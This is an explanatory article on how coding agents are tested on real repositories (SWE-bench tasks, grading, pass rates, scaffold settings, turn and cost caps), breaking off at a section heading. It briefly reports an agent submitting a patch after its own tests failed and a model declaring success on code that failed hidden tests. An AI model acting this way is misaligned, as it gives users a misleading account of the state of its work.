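# Testing coding agents on real software repositories: scaffolds, turn limits and what pass rates show

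## How a coding agent is run and graded on a repository

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands in a loop. To test an agent, researchers give it a past version of a real software project and a written request, usually a bug report, then run tests on the code it leaves behind. They repeat this for hundreds of requests and publish the share on which the tests pass. AI companies quote this pass rate when they release a new model. It depends on the model, the program around it, the limits on each run, the machine and the tests, although readers mostly take it as a measure of programming skill.

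Many tests of this kind follow the design of *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, which uses terms from ordinary software work. A repository is a project's folder of files along with the history of changes to them, and a commit is one saved state in that history. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an issue. To address an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers either merge into the code or reject. Well-run projects also have many automated tests, short programs that call the code and check that it does what it should.

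### One task from start to finish

Django, a Python framework for building websites, includes a login form. A developer whose site limited usernames to six characters found that the form enforced this limit under Django 2.0 but not under 2.1. The page had lost its `maxlength` attribute, the HTML that makes a browser refuse further typing. The developer's forum post, *Possible AuthenticationForm Max Length Regression in Django 2.1?*, shows the expected HTML. Mariusz Felisiak, a Django maintainer, agreed on the project's mailing list that this was a regression, meaning a fault introduced by a newer version. Earlier versions had set the maximum at 254 characters for every site. The newer version was supposed to read it from the site's own definition of a user, but the change dropped the attribute.

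Felisiak's resulting ticket from September 2019, *AuthenticationForm's username field doesn't set maxlength HTML attribute*, contains only one sentence restating the title, a pointer to the change that caused the fault, and two links. That text is the request in django__django-11790, one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection from SWE-bench. 11790 is the number of the pull request that fixed the bug.

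A task instance is one test item. It includes the request, the name of the repository, and the base commit, which is the state of the code just before the developers' fix was added. It also includes the fix, called the reference patch (or the gold patch in many papers), a test patch with the tests that the developers added or changed along with the fix, and two lists of the tests that a solution must pass. According to Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent gets only the request and the repository.

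The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that any suitable machine can start from a stored image. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, has examined the layers of these images, using a neighbouring Django task as the example. The bottom layer is a plain Linux system. The middle layer adds Python 3.6 and the libraries that Django needed at the time. The top layer is specific to the task. A script copies the Django repository, resets it to the base commit, removes the link to the online original and installs the result. SWE-bench's 850 Django tasks share just 12 versions of the middle layer. This setup is necessary because old code needs old libraries, and some of the tasks date back to 2015 and need an outdated version of Python.

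A run is one complete attempt at one task. It starts when the scaffold, the program around the model, sends the model its prompt. The scaffold includes the prompts, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. The prompt that Epoch AI describes in *SWE-bench Verified* contains the issue text, the repository, the available tools and the number of tokens (chunks of text) the run may use. It also includes an instruction to leave the existing tests alone. The grader uses the project's own tests, so a model that renames a method and changes the tests to match may fail even if its code is sensible.

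The run then proceeds in turns. In each turn, the model chooses an action, such as a shell command or a file edit, the scaffold carries it out in the container, and the output goes back to the model. Anthropic has published a typical successful run by its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The model listed the files in the repository, wrote a small script to reproduce the bug from the issue, and ran it to confirm that the bug appeared. It then changed the source code, ran the script again, and submitted after 12 turns. Other tasks took it more than a hundred turns, and some runs ended only because the model had run out of room for more text.

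*XFlow* (2026), a paper on a system that wraps agents in checkable rules, describes two attempts at the Django task. In one, an agent using mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold, found the login form and edited the username field in the right place. But its new line stored the maximum length as text, `str(max_length)`, while the rest of the code uses an integer. The agent ran Django's existing login tests, got a failure, and submitted its patch anyway. In the other attempt, a rule blocked any submission after a failed check. The agent was told to keep revising, removed the conversion to text, reran the login form tests successfully, and then submitted its patch.

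A patch records the agent's final code changes in a standard format that marks each added line with a plus and each removed line with a minus. The grader receives none of the agent's other output, such as its reasoning, commands or closing summary. A SWE-bench submission has three fields: the task's name, the model's name and the text of the patch.

A grading program then sets up the repository again from scratch. In the procedure used by Jimenez and colleagues, it checks out the base commit, installs the project, adds the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the test files that the original pull request changed. If the agent's patch does not apply, the grader fixes the patch's formatting and tries once more. If that also fails, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the grader reads the test log and records whether each test passed or failed. The same program can grade the reference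 patches, and a failure there suggests that the environment is broken.

The hidden tests go into the container only after the agent has finished. On the Django task, the patch that stored a number passed them and the patch that stored text failed. A browser would receive the same HTML from either patch, but the tests evidently check the stored value, and in Python the text "254" does not equal the number 254. Whether such a result is fair depends on the quality of the tests, which the grader has no way to assess.

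### All or nothing

The grader uses two kinds of tests. A fail-to-pass test fails before the change and must pass after it, which checks that the bug is fixed. A pass-to-pass test passes before the change and must still pass afterwards, which checks that the fix hasn't broken something else. The grader counts a task as resolved only if all the tests of both kinds pass. A test missing from the log, perhaps because the program crashed before reaching it, counts as failed.

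Take an invented task with four fail-to-pass tests and 51 pass-to-pass tests. (In SWE-bench the median task has 51 tests of old behaviour.)

| What the agent hands in | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | All tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete fix | 4 of 4 | 51 of 51 | 100% | 1 |
| A fix that misses one case | 3 of 4 | 51 of 51 | 98% | 0 |
| A complete fix that breaks one old feature | 4 of 4 | 50 of 51 | 98% | 0 |
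| Nothing at all | 0 of 4 | 51 of 51 | 93% | 0 |

The rule gives the two middle rows the same zero as an agent that did nothing, which can look harsh. The bottom row shows why nobody simply reports the percentage of tests passed instead. Most of the tests check things that already worked, so an agent can score 93% by leaving the code alone. *SWE-Next* (2026), a project that builds such tasks in large numbers, reports a real case. An agent working on Yamale, a tool for validating data files, read the relevant code, ran the tests, wrote a summary of the problem and finished without changing a line. Of the 19 tests that counted, 11 behaved as required, and the run was correctly recorded as a failure.

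Genuine attempts at a fix fairly often come close but fail. Jimenez and colleagues analyze an example from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue concerned how a heading was formatted when a particular setting was on. The model edited the correct function, but made it behave as though the setting were always on. The patch failed because one of the tests builds a page with the setting off.

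### From single verdicts to a pass rate

The resolved rate is the share of tasks on which every required test passes. Over $N$ tasks, it is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is 1 if the agent resolves task $i$ and 0 otherwise. People nearly always mean the resolved rate when they talk about a coding agent's pass rate.

Some benchmarks add a measure of partial success called the test pass share, which is the average fraction of fail-to-pass tests passed per task. If task $i$ has $F_i$ fail-to-pass tests and the agent's code passes $f_i$ of them, the test pass share over $N$ tasks is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i/F_i$. The measure excludes pass-to-pass tests, so an agent that changes nothing scores zero. If the four rows of the table were the results on four different tasks, the resolved rate would be 25% and the test pass share 69%. The gap between the two can be informative only where tasks have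 several fail-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of SWE-bench tasks have two or more. The other 60% have exactly one, so there is no partial success to measure on them.

The model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A score therefore has to be reported with the number of attempts allowed. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run solves a task, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs does. If each run solves a given task independently with probability $p$, then pass@1 is $p$ and pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

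Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%, because repeated attempts solve no new tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so testers estimate it. They run the agent $n$ times on a task, count $c$ successes, and compute

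$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from the $n$ all failed. With three successes in ten runs, the estimated pass@1 is 30% and the estimated pass@5 is about 92%.

A high pass@k is less useful to a user than it may seem, because someone still has to identify the correct patch among the $k$ attempts. The benchmark uses hidden tests to do this, but a programmer with a new bug doesn't have them, so Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-run pass@1 as the figure closest to everyday use.

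### Why run the code at all

Building thousands of containers is cumbersome. Epoch AI calculated that the original SWE-bench images took up 684 GiB of disk space, and had to rework them to reduce that to 67 GiB. Scoring the agent's patch by its textual similarity to the reference patch would take far fewer resources.

In the Django task, the failing patch and the passing one differ at the decisive spot by the five characters of `str()`, so a similarity measure would score them almost equally. It would also underrate correct patches that are written differently from the reference. The average reference patch in SWE-bench adds or removes about 33 lines across three functions, and there are many ways to write 33 lines that do the same job. Jimenez and colleagues wanted agents to be free to find solutions that the original developers had not thought of. Running the tests allows for that, since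 the result depends only on what the code does.

Another way to reduce the use of containers is to have a language model predict the test results. *SWE-World* (2026) does this to train agents without containers. A model reads the agent's patch, the reference patch and both lists of tests, reasons in words about what each test would do, and writes a predicted test report. The scoring rule is unchanged, so the agent's reward is zero if the model expects any fail-to-pass test to fail. This is reasonable for training, when an agent needs huge numbers of practice runs. It is a weaker way to measure agents, because the model has to predict what Python would do instead of running the tests. On the Django patch, it would have to notice that a harmless-looking conversion to text makes an equality check fail.

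An agent's own judgment that it has succeeded can't replace hidden tests. Anthropic found that its model, which could not see these tests, often finished a task as if it had succeeded, even though its code failed them.

Code can pass the tests without being good. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable work, and that generated code is often less thorough or readable than code written by people. But running the tests does give a result based on how the code behaves, and another laboratory can check that result by running the same tests again.

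### Where the tasks come from

Writing a good programming exercise with a full set of tests takes hours. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that open-source developers had already written thousands of them without meaning to. Whenever a developer fixes a reported bug and adds a test for it, the issue is an exercise, the fix is a model answer and the test is a marking scheme. Mining these from GitHub took three stages:

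1. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories.
2. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that referred to an issue they resolved (with a phrase like "fixes #24"), and that changed at least one test file. That left 11,407.
3. They ran the tests of each candidate with and without the fix, and threw out every case where no test went from fail to pass or where something would not install or run. That left 2,294.

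Only 850 of the 2,880 Django candidates survived the last stage. That stage also produces the two lists of tests for each bug, which are based on test results rather than chosen by hand. A test is fail-to-pass if it failed in the run without the fix and passed in the run with it.

A script splits each pull request by file name. Changes to files with "test" in their path go into the test patch, and all other changes go into the reference patch. The request includes only text written before the developer's first commit, because later comments could reveal the fix. The pipeline also drops tasks whose tests call a function that the fix introduced, because an agent would have to guess the function's name.

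The tasks typically require a small change to a large codebase. The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The average issue is 195 words long, and the reference patch changes one or two files.

Nobody had reviewed the tasks individually, and some turned out to be unfair or impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with the creators of SWE-bench to fix this. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task. They graded from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer. A task was removed if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

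That standard removed 68.3% of the tasks, more often because of their tests than because of their wording. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict, but it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many of the long tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, only 45 of the 500 were estimated to take more than an hour, while 196 were estimated to take under 15 minutes. The release also included a new grader that runs everything in containers, whereas the 2023 version used ordinary Python environments.

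Others have since carried the recipe to Java and further languages, and to issues that come with screenshots. Four benchmarks mark the main line:

- SWE-bench (October 2023) turned merged pull requests from 12 Python repositories into 2,294 tasks with tests that run.
- SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) cut these down to 500 that developers had checked by hand.
- SWE-Bench Pro (2025) moved to harder tasks that call for longer work in more complex repositories, as the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes it.
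- FeatureBench (2026) asks agents to build whole features.

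## What a scaffold does and which settings it fixes

A language model can only take in and produce text, so the scaffold opens files and runs tests for it, reports the results, and decides when the run is over. Details of the scaffold can determine the outcome. On the Django login form, the attempt that passed was the one in which a rule blocked submission after a failed check.

OpenHands is a convenient scaffold to examine because its code is open and researchers use it widely. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team later rebuilt its core as a library that other programs can build on.

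### The loop

OpenHands stores a run as a list of events in the order they happened. An action event records what the model asked to do, such as running Django's login tests. An observation event records what came back, such as the failure that those tests printed. On each turn, the scaffold converts the events into messages and sends them to the model, which chooses the next action. The model has no other memory of the run. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

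```
events = [system prompt, request]
turns = 0
repeat:
    if turns = turn cap:               end the run (cap)
    if recent events keep repeating:   end the run (stuck)
    turns = turns + 1
    if the history is too long:
        replace its middle with a summary
        go back to the top of the loop
    reply  = model(history)
    action = parse(reply)
    add action to events
    if action is "finish":             end the run (finished)
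    observation = result of carrying out the action
    add observation to events
```

An error that the scaffold can't recover from also ends the run. The evaluator then collects the code changes as the patch.

### Tools and the sandbox

An evaluator typically gives the agent a terminal and a file editor. The kit adds two more tools by default, one for writing down a thought and one for finishing. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a standard data format. The kit checks the arguments against the tool's definition, carries out the action and turns the result into an observation. If the arguments are malformed, nothing runs and the model has to try again. So the model has to get the format right, which has little to do with programming skill.

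For models with no built-in way to call tools, the kit describes the tools in the prompt and uses pattern matching to find the calls in the model's reply. Two models tested with the same version of OpenHands may therefore use different interfaces.

A model could do all its editing with shell commands, but replacing a few lines in the middle of a long file that way is awkward. The original OpenHands team added a special tool only where a model could not easily write the code itself, or where the job needed a second model. They added one for editing particular lines but not for reading spreadsheets, since models could already use the usual Python library for that.

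In *Evaluation of LLMs as Coding Agents on SWE-Bench (at 30x Speed!)*, Neubig and Wang explain that a sandbox lets the agent run any code a developer could without damaging the computer it runs on. In the 2024 design, every action went to a small server inside a Docker container, which ran it and sent back the result. Containers also make it easy to run tasks in parallel. Neubig and Wang ran 32 at once and cut a 300-task evaluation from days to hours.

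The rebuilt kit makes the container optional. By default, the agent works directly on the machine that runs the scaffold, which suits a developer who wants help with local files, so an evaluator has to switch the container on. Wang and colleagues made this change partly because the agent and its sandbox had been separate processes, and one could crash while the other kept running.

### Keeping the history short

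The scaffold resends the history on every turn, so long runs get expensive. If each turn adds $s$ tokens, the scaffold sends about $st$ tokens on turn $t$ and about $sT(T+1)/2$ over a run of $T$ turns. At 1,000 tokens a turn, 100 turns come to about 5 million tokens and 200 turns to about 20 million. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, but the model still has to find the relevant information in an increasingly long history.

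When the history passes a set number of events, OpenHands has a language model summarize the middle part and sends the summary in its place. According to OpenHands' *Condenser*, the scaffold keeps the first few events, which usually hold the instructions, along with the most recent ones, and brings the total down to half the limit. With a limit of 240 events and the first two protected, the 241st event triggers a summary. The scaffold then sends the model the first two events, one summary that replaces 122 events, and the latest 117. The full log stays on disk.

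Smith (2025), in *OpenHands Context Condensensation for More Efficient AI Agents*, tested an early version of condensing on part of SWE-bench Verified. The cost per turn fell by more than half once condensing began. The agent solved 54% of the tasks with condensing and 53% without it, which shows no sign of harm, but a one-point difference on a subset is too small to show a benefit. The agent needed somewhat more turns because it occasionally spent one on condensing, which uses up part of the turn cap.

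The summary covers the user's goals, the progress so far, the remaining work, and technical details such as important files and failing tests. A model continuing from the summary may well retry a failed approach if the summary leaves it out.

### How a run ends

A run normally ends when the model calls the finish tool. The model must judge whether the work is done, and Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be confident about code that failed the hidden tests. Finishing too early leaves a bug in place, but if the model never calls the tool, the run keeps costing money until something else stops it.

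The turn cap is one of those things. Another is loop detection. OpenHands checks for five patterns by default:

- the same action produces the same observation four times;
- the same action produces an error three times;
- the agent sends three messages in a row without making progress;
- two pairs of actions and observations alternate for six cycles;
- the history repeatedly exceeds what the model can read.

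The check compares the content of events, including the thought attached to each action, and ignores details such as timestamps. An agent that repeats a useless command would presumably not trigger the first rule if it explained the command differently each time. An agent that keeps checking on a slow build might trigger it.

A run can also end because of an error unrelated to the model, and the evaluator then has to decide whether to repeat it or score it as a failure. Wang and colleagues compared the two generations of OpenHands over 15 days of ordinary use. The old one caused 78 errors per 1,000 conversations and the new one 30, not counting failures at the model providers. Most of the old one's errors came from communication between the agent's process and its sandbox, while most of the new one's came from a single bug in condensing, which the team has since fixed.

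The kit records each completed run as "finished", "error" or "stuck". It has no separate label for runs that reach the turn cap, so finding out how often the cap ended a run also requires counting turns.

Scaffold designers also choose what happens to unfinished code. Epoch AI's scaffold forces the model to submit its current work when it exceeds a limit, and that work may already contain a correct fix. The same code would get no credit under a scaffold that accepts only what the model explicitly submits.

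### One shell and a short prompt

The SWE-bench team maintains a much smaller scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* puts it at about 100 lines of Python. The scaffold gives the model a short prompt and one tool, a bash shell, with no file editor. It adds each step to the messages and sends them all again, without summarizing old events.

Each command in mini-SWE-agent also runs in a new shell, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command as it would in an ordinary terminal session. To run tests in another folder, the model has to move there and run them in a single command, or give the full path. The developers chose this design for stability, and it makes it easy to run the commands in a container.

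According to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own version of the setup, the model submits by printing a fixed line of text followed by its patch. A run that reaches the cap before this step therefore submits nothing, unless the evaluator retrieves the changes some other way.

With so little help from the scaffold, the model has to know how to search a repository and edit files from the command line, and how to keep its output short enough to read. Current models have seen a lot of shell usage in training, which is probably why such a bare design works. The developers consider it a good baseline because it keeps the focus on the model rather than the scaffold.

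Commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are more elaborate than mini-SWE-agent. They serve developers who may work with an agent for hours, and each company can adapt its product to its own models. In a feature comparison from October 2025, Wang and colleagues report that the kit behind Claude Code supports condensing, reads instruction files from the repository, and can hand subtasks to other agents. With these features, a model has to delegate sensibly and follow standing instructions, which it does not have to do in mini-SWE-agent.

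Products also handle limits differently. Anthropic says the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, unless a developer caps turns or spending. According to *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex summarizes long sessions by default. Version 0.153.0, from September 2026, made the automatic summary optional. It also has an experimental mode that shows the model its token budget and lets it move to a fresh context with no summary. In that mode, the model would have to save anything important in files before moving on.

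### Two policies for comparing models

SWE-bench's main leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that make several attempts at a task and review them. Its creators originally wanted to compare language models, so they also test models with mini-SWE-agent in the same configuration. The maintainers say they do not tune mini-SWE-agent for higher scores, though they make general fixes and clarify the prompt. The leaderboard shows which version of mini-SWE-agent produced each result.

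Even this policy could not keep the test constant. The scaffold extracted commands from the model's text in its 1.x releases but uses tool calls in 2.x. The maintainers also changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words; at zero, it nearly always picks the most likely one. They set it to zero for 1.x where the model allowed that, and leave it unset for 2.x. They warn that results from the two series are not necessarily comparable.

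Epoch AI also uses a simple loop, but offers three tools: a shell, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style. It included both editing tools because they go with the two leading programming interfaces for coding models and have changed little over several generations. After each turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left. A run can use up to 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens reread from the provider's cache. Epoch has seen runs reach these limits only in abnormal cases, such as a model stuck in a loop.

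Epoch blocks network access and deletes the repository's history from after the issue, because the agent could use either to find the human fix. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. In February 2026, it upgraded the scaffold, the containers and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default. It lists Claude Code and Codex as separate scaffolds.

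Giving every model the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer in one sense, but a model may do better with tools that resemble the ones it trained on. Under either policy, a score measures how the model performs in that setup and is weaker evidence of how it would perform in its maker's own product.

### The settings and their defaults

An evaluator fixes every setting in the loop, often by keeping the default. The OpenHands values below come from the kit's reference page, *Get Conversation*, as of June 2026. OpenHands still listed the same turn cap in August and had not changed the temperature rule or the time limit on model calls by November.

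The values in the other column can vary widely. EvalScope allows 250 turns in its version of mini-SWE-agent's setup. CooperBench, a benchmark that can also run mini-SWE-agent, has default limits of 100 turns and one dollar. A wrapper from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, runs OpenHands with a default limit of 20 turns.

| Setting | OpenHands kit, June 2026 | Other values in use or on offer |
|---|---|---|
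| Prompt | Built-in template, which the evaluator can replace or extend | Epoch AI: short prompt close to the one for mini-SWE-agent |
| Tools | Finish and think, plus those the evaluator lists | mini-SWE-agent: one shell |
| Turn cap | 500 | EvalScope: 250; CooperBench: 100; Hazy Research: 20 |
| Cost cap | None | CooperBench: $1; Epoch AI: token limits instead |
| Time limit | 300 seconds per model call | EvalScope: 60 seconds per shell command |
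| History length | 240 events before condensing | mini-SWE-agent: everything |
| Temperature | 0 for most models; the provider's default for reasoning models | SWE-bench leaderboard: 0 in 1.x where supported, unset in 2.x |
| Reasoning effort | High | None, low, medium or extra high |
| Network access | Depends on the machine or container | Epoch AI: none |
| Attempts | One, with optional retries | SWE-bench leaderboard: some systems make several |

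A command timeout stops a shell command that takes too long, which matters when a project's tests are slow. A model-call timeout ends the wait for a model response that doesn't arrive, and OpenHands then retries the call up to five times.

Reasoning effort sets how much a model thinks before it replies. It applies only to models trained to reason at length, and the provider decides what "high" means. OpenHands also shortens long items to roughly 30,000 characters before sending them to the model. The end of a long test log can matter a great deal, but few benchmark reports are likely to mention this limit.

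A result that looks like a single run can include several attempts. OpenHands, for example, has an optional critic, a program that scores the agent's work. If the evaluator turns on refinement, the scaffold automatically retries when the score is too low, by default up to three times, so the agent can get more chances than one without a critic.

A run capped at 20 turns and one capped at 500 test different things. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that took 12 turns would fit under either cap, but a 20-turn cap would have cut off the runs that took more than 100.

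### Why "run with OpenHands" is not enough

A scaffold's default settings can change between versions. When the history reached the model's context limit, OpenHands 0.26.0 (February 2025) cut it in half. Later versions summarized it by default instead. Version 1.2.0, released on January 15, 2026, raised the threshold for condensing from 120 events to 240. The project's release notes, copied in changelogs-info's *OpenHands*, record this increase, and the official reference page gives the new value.

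A turn usually adds two events, an action and an observation, so the change moved the first summary from about turn 60 to about turn 120. In Wang and colleagues' log of 433 SWE-bench Verified runs, the average run has 92 events and the longest has 358. An average run would not reach either limit. A run with 200 events would continue from a summary under the old default but keep its whole history under the new one.

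The documentation doesn't always make clear which settings a scaffold uses. In May 2026, the project's page on condensing still listed a limit of 120 events, with the first four protected. The reference page lists a limit of 240 events, with the first two protected.

Version numbers are also ambiguous, because the OpenHands command-line program reached 1.0.0 in October 2025 and the main application reached its own 1.0.0 in December, when it moved to the new kit. Default models differ too. OpenHands' *Agent Canvas 1.10.0* (2026) made GLM 5.2 the default in that application in August, while the kit's reference page names Claude Sonnet 4. OpenHands' *Release Notes* describe a setting in the enterprise edition that allows third-party agents, so the loop might not be OpenHands' own.

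The kit can load instructions from a public collection, so the prompt can change without a new release. This option is off by default. The kit can also include the current date in the prompt, which is usually harmless but means that a run repeated a month later starts from slightly different text.

The old and rebuilt versions of OpenHands both scored 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the old version scored 64.6% and the new one 72.8%, a gain that Wang and colleagues attribute to the new version's support for extended thinking. Both of these scores could be reported as "Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenHands", although they differ by 8.2 points. A scaffold that shows no disadvantage with one model can still limit the score of the next.

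Copying a default creates a smaller problem, because the default can change later. FeatureBench capped its OpenHands runs at 500 turns, the same as the kit's default. Without the number, a reader would have to find out what the default was at the time.

For someone else to repeat a test, a report needs to state at least:

- the scaffold's exact version or commit, which edition it was, and the full prompt;
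- the exact model, with its temperature and reasoning effort;
- the tools, and whether the model called them through the provider's interface or in plain text;
- how the scaffold shortened the history, and at what length;
- the caps on turns and on money or tokens, the timeouts, and what happened to unfinished code;
- the container image, the network rules, and how much of the repository's history the agent could see;
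- which tasks were run, how many attempts each one got, and how the evaluator chose among them or handled crashes.

Most of these settings fit in one configuration file, which an evaluator can publish with the results. The event logs are worth publishing too, because they show what the model received and how each run ended, including the effects of unrecorded defaults.

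## How limits on turns, money and time change the score

Suppose an evaluator stops every run at turn 50. Some of the stopped runs would have solved the task with a few more turns, so stopping them lowers the score. Others would have failed anyway, so stopping them saves money without changing the score. A cap can also affect runs that never reach it. If the scaffold tells the agent how many turns are left, the agent may start editing sooner or test its code less before submitting it.

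A pass rate mixes these effects together. It also depends on whether the grader accepts unfinished code.

### Why long runs are expensive

Evaluators cap runs mainly to control cost. Because the scaffold resends the history on every turn, input tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-turn run sends 1,000 × (50 × 51)/2, or about 1.3 million tokens. A 100-turn run sends about 5.05 million, about three-quarters of them in the last 50 turns.

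In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) let an agent work on 100 tasks with no turn limit and measured the cost. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the average run took 57 turns and sent 1.86 million input tokens, which implies that the history grew by roughly 1,100 tokens per turn. The model wrote only about 18,000 tokens per task, and input accounted for $558 of the $585 bill. Resending the history cost about 20 cents at turn 57, compared with 2 cents at turn 5.

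Gao and Peng had switched off prompt caching, the provider's discount for rereading stored text. Suppose rereading costs a tenth of the normal $3 per million tokens. For the 100-turn run, the provider then charges full price for 100,000 new tokens and the reduced price for 4.95 million old ones, which cuts the input cost from $15.15 to $1.79. The 50-turn run drops from $3.83 to $0.52. Doubling the number of turns still more than triples the cost, because the amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of turns. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) estimated the cost of real runs by applying list prices to their recorded token use. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent kit, 97% of its input tokens came from the cache, and rereading them still made up 58% of the estimated cost.

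Caching also changes how many turns a spending limit allows. *Scrouting* (2026) describes an official low-budget setting for SWE-Bench Pro that stops a run after 50 model calls or $2. At Claude 4 Sonnet's prices and the growth rate above, $2 pays for about 33 turns without caching and about 85 with it. So a run would reach the $2 limit first without caching, but the 50-call limit first with it.

Token limits are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives Claude a token allowance for a whole run and counts each token only once, even if the scaffold resends it. The 100-turn run would use about 100,000 tokens by that count, but 5 million if every resend were included.

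### What happened when Gao and Peng capped the turns

Gao and Peng drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, keeping each repository's share the same as in the full benchmark, so 47 come from Django. They used TRAE Agent, an open-source scaffold from ByteDance, with a shell, a file editor and a tool for declaring the task done. They tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1, all from 2025.

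Researchers first ran each model without a cap on turns and recorded how many it used. They then ran the tasks again with caps at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those counts. In these capped runs, the scaffold added a line after every tool result showing how many turns the agent had left.

Gao and Peng also estimated what would happen without the reminders, but did not run that experiment. They took the uncapped runs and counted a success as a failure if it had taken more turns than the cap allowed.

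| Model | Cap in turns (rounded) | Solved, with reminders | Solved, uncapped runs cut off on paper | Cost of the reminded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 75% (no reminders) | – | $585 |
| | 44 | 60% | 24% | $313 |
| | 52 | 63% | 46% | $384 |
| | 64 | 71% | 63% | $447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 63% (no reminders) | – | $408 |
| | 19 | 26% | 20% | $51 |
| | 29 | 52% | 39% | $82 |
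| | 45 | 65% | 54% | $129 |
| GPT 4.1 | None | 62% (no reminders) | – | $322 |
| | 39 | 49% | 24% | $120 |
| | 50 | 57% | 40% | $163 |
| | 66 | 57% | 54% | $198 |

Gao and Peng quote relative percentage changes, so they describe Claude's fall from 75% to 60%, which is 15 percentage points, as a 20% drop. Gemini's 58.73% drop at the tightest cap is 37 points, and its 3.17% gain at the loosest cap is two tasks.

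The 64-turn cap shows two of the effects separately. Of Claude's 100 uncapped runs, 25 took longer than 64 turns, and 12 of those eventually solved the task. A cap hidden from the agent would have removed those 12 successes, leaving 63, and stopped 13 runs that failed anyway. With the countdown, Claude solved 71 tasks under the cap and left only three without a patch.

At 44 turns the gap is much wider, 60% against 24%, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the reminders. Because the cap is set at the 25th percentile, only about a quarter of the uncapped runs finish within it. Claude finished 27 of them in time and got 24 right, so the calculated score could hardly have been higher. The calculation also assumes that an agent stopped at turn 44 submits nothing. Many of those agents had presumably edited the code by then, and some would have passed if the scaffold had submitted the code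 as it stood.

Gemini's collapse at its tightest cap may be due to how low that cap was. Each model's caps were based on its own uncapped runs, and Gemini normally used far fewer turns than the other two models, so its tightest cap was 19 turns, less than half of what Claude and GPT 4.1 got. With that cap, Gemini produced no patch on 63 tasks. Gao and Peng describe a threshold below which Gemini breaks down, while the other two decline gradually, but Claude might have done no better with 19 turns.

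Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile as the best compromise because costs fell by 24% to 68% at that setting, while the solve rate changed by between −5 and +2 points. The savings are large enough to take seriously, though caching would change their size. The small differences in solve rate are much less certain, because each setting had one run per task and a score of 63% on 100 tasks has a standard error of almost five points.

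Gao and Peng looked closely at a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, to explain why a capped agent might do better. With a 45-turn cap, Gemini found and fixed the cause in 35 turns. Without a cap, it misread the error message, rewrote the same method repeatedly, introduced new errors and failed after 82 turns. When Gao and Peng ran each version ten more times, the capped agent solved the task eight times and the uncapped one four times. This suggests that a cap can help, but ten runs of each are too few to rule out chance, and Gao and Peng had picked the task because the first two runs came out differently.

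They also tried giving extra turns on demand. The agent started with a lower cap and, if it ran out of turns before finishing, got one extension to the next cap.

| Model | Most turns allowed | Fixed cap: solved, cost | Extension on demand: solved, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52 | 63%, $384 | 64%, $324 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 52%, $82 | 55%, $78 |
| GPT 4.1 | 50 | 57%, $163 | 57%, $123 |
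| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64 | 71%, $447 | 70%, $387 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 65%, $129 | 64%, $98 |
| GPT 4.1 | 66 | 57%, $198 | 59%, $174 |

Starting agents with a lower turn cap and extending it later cut costs by 6% to 24% compared with a fixed cap at the same maximum, and made little difference to the number of tasks solved. Unused turns cost nothing, so Gao and Peng's explanation that a high fixed cap wastes turns on easy tasks can't be quite right. The agent does see a different number of turns left, and a lower number probably makes it finish sooner. If so, the saving comes entirely from a change in behaviour, and would disappear if the scaffold didn't show the agent its cap.

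### Does it help to tell the agent?

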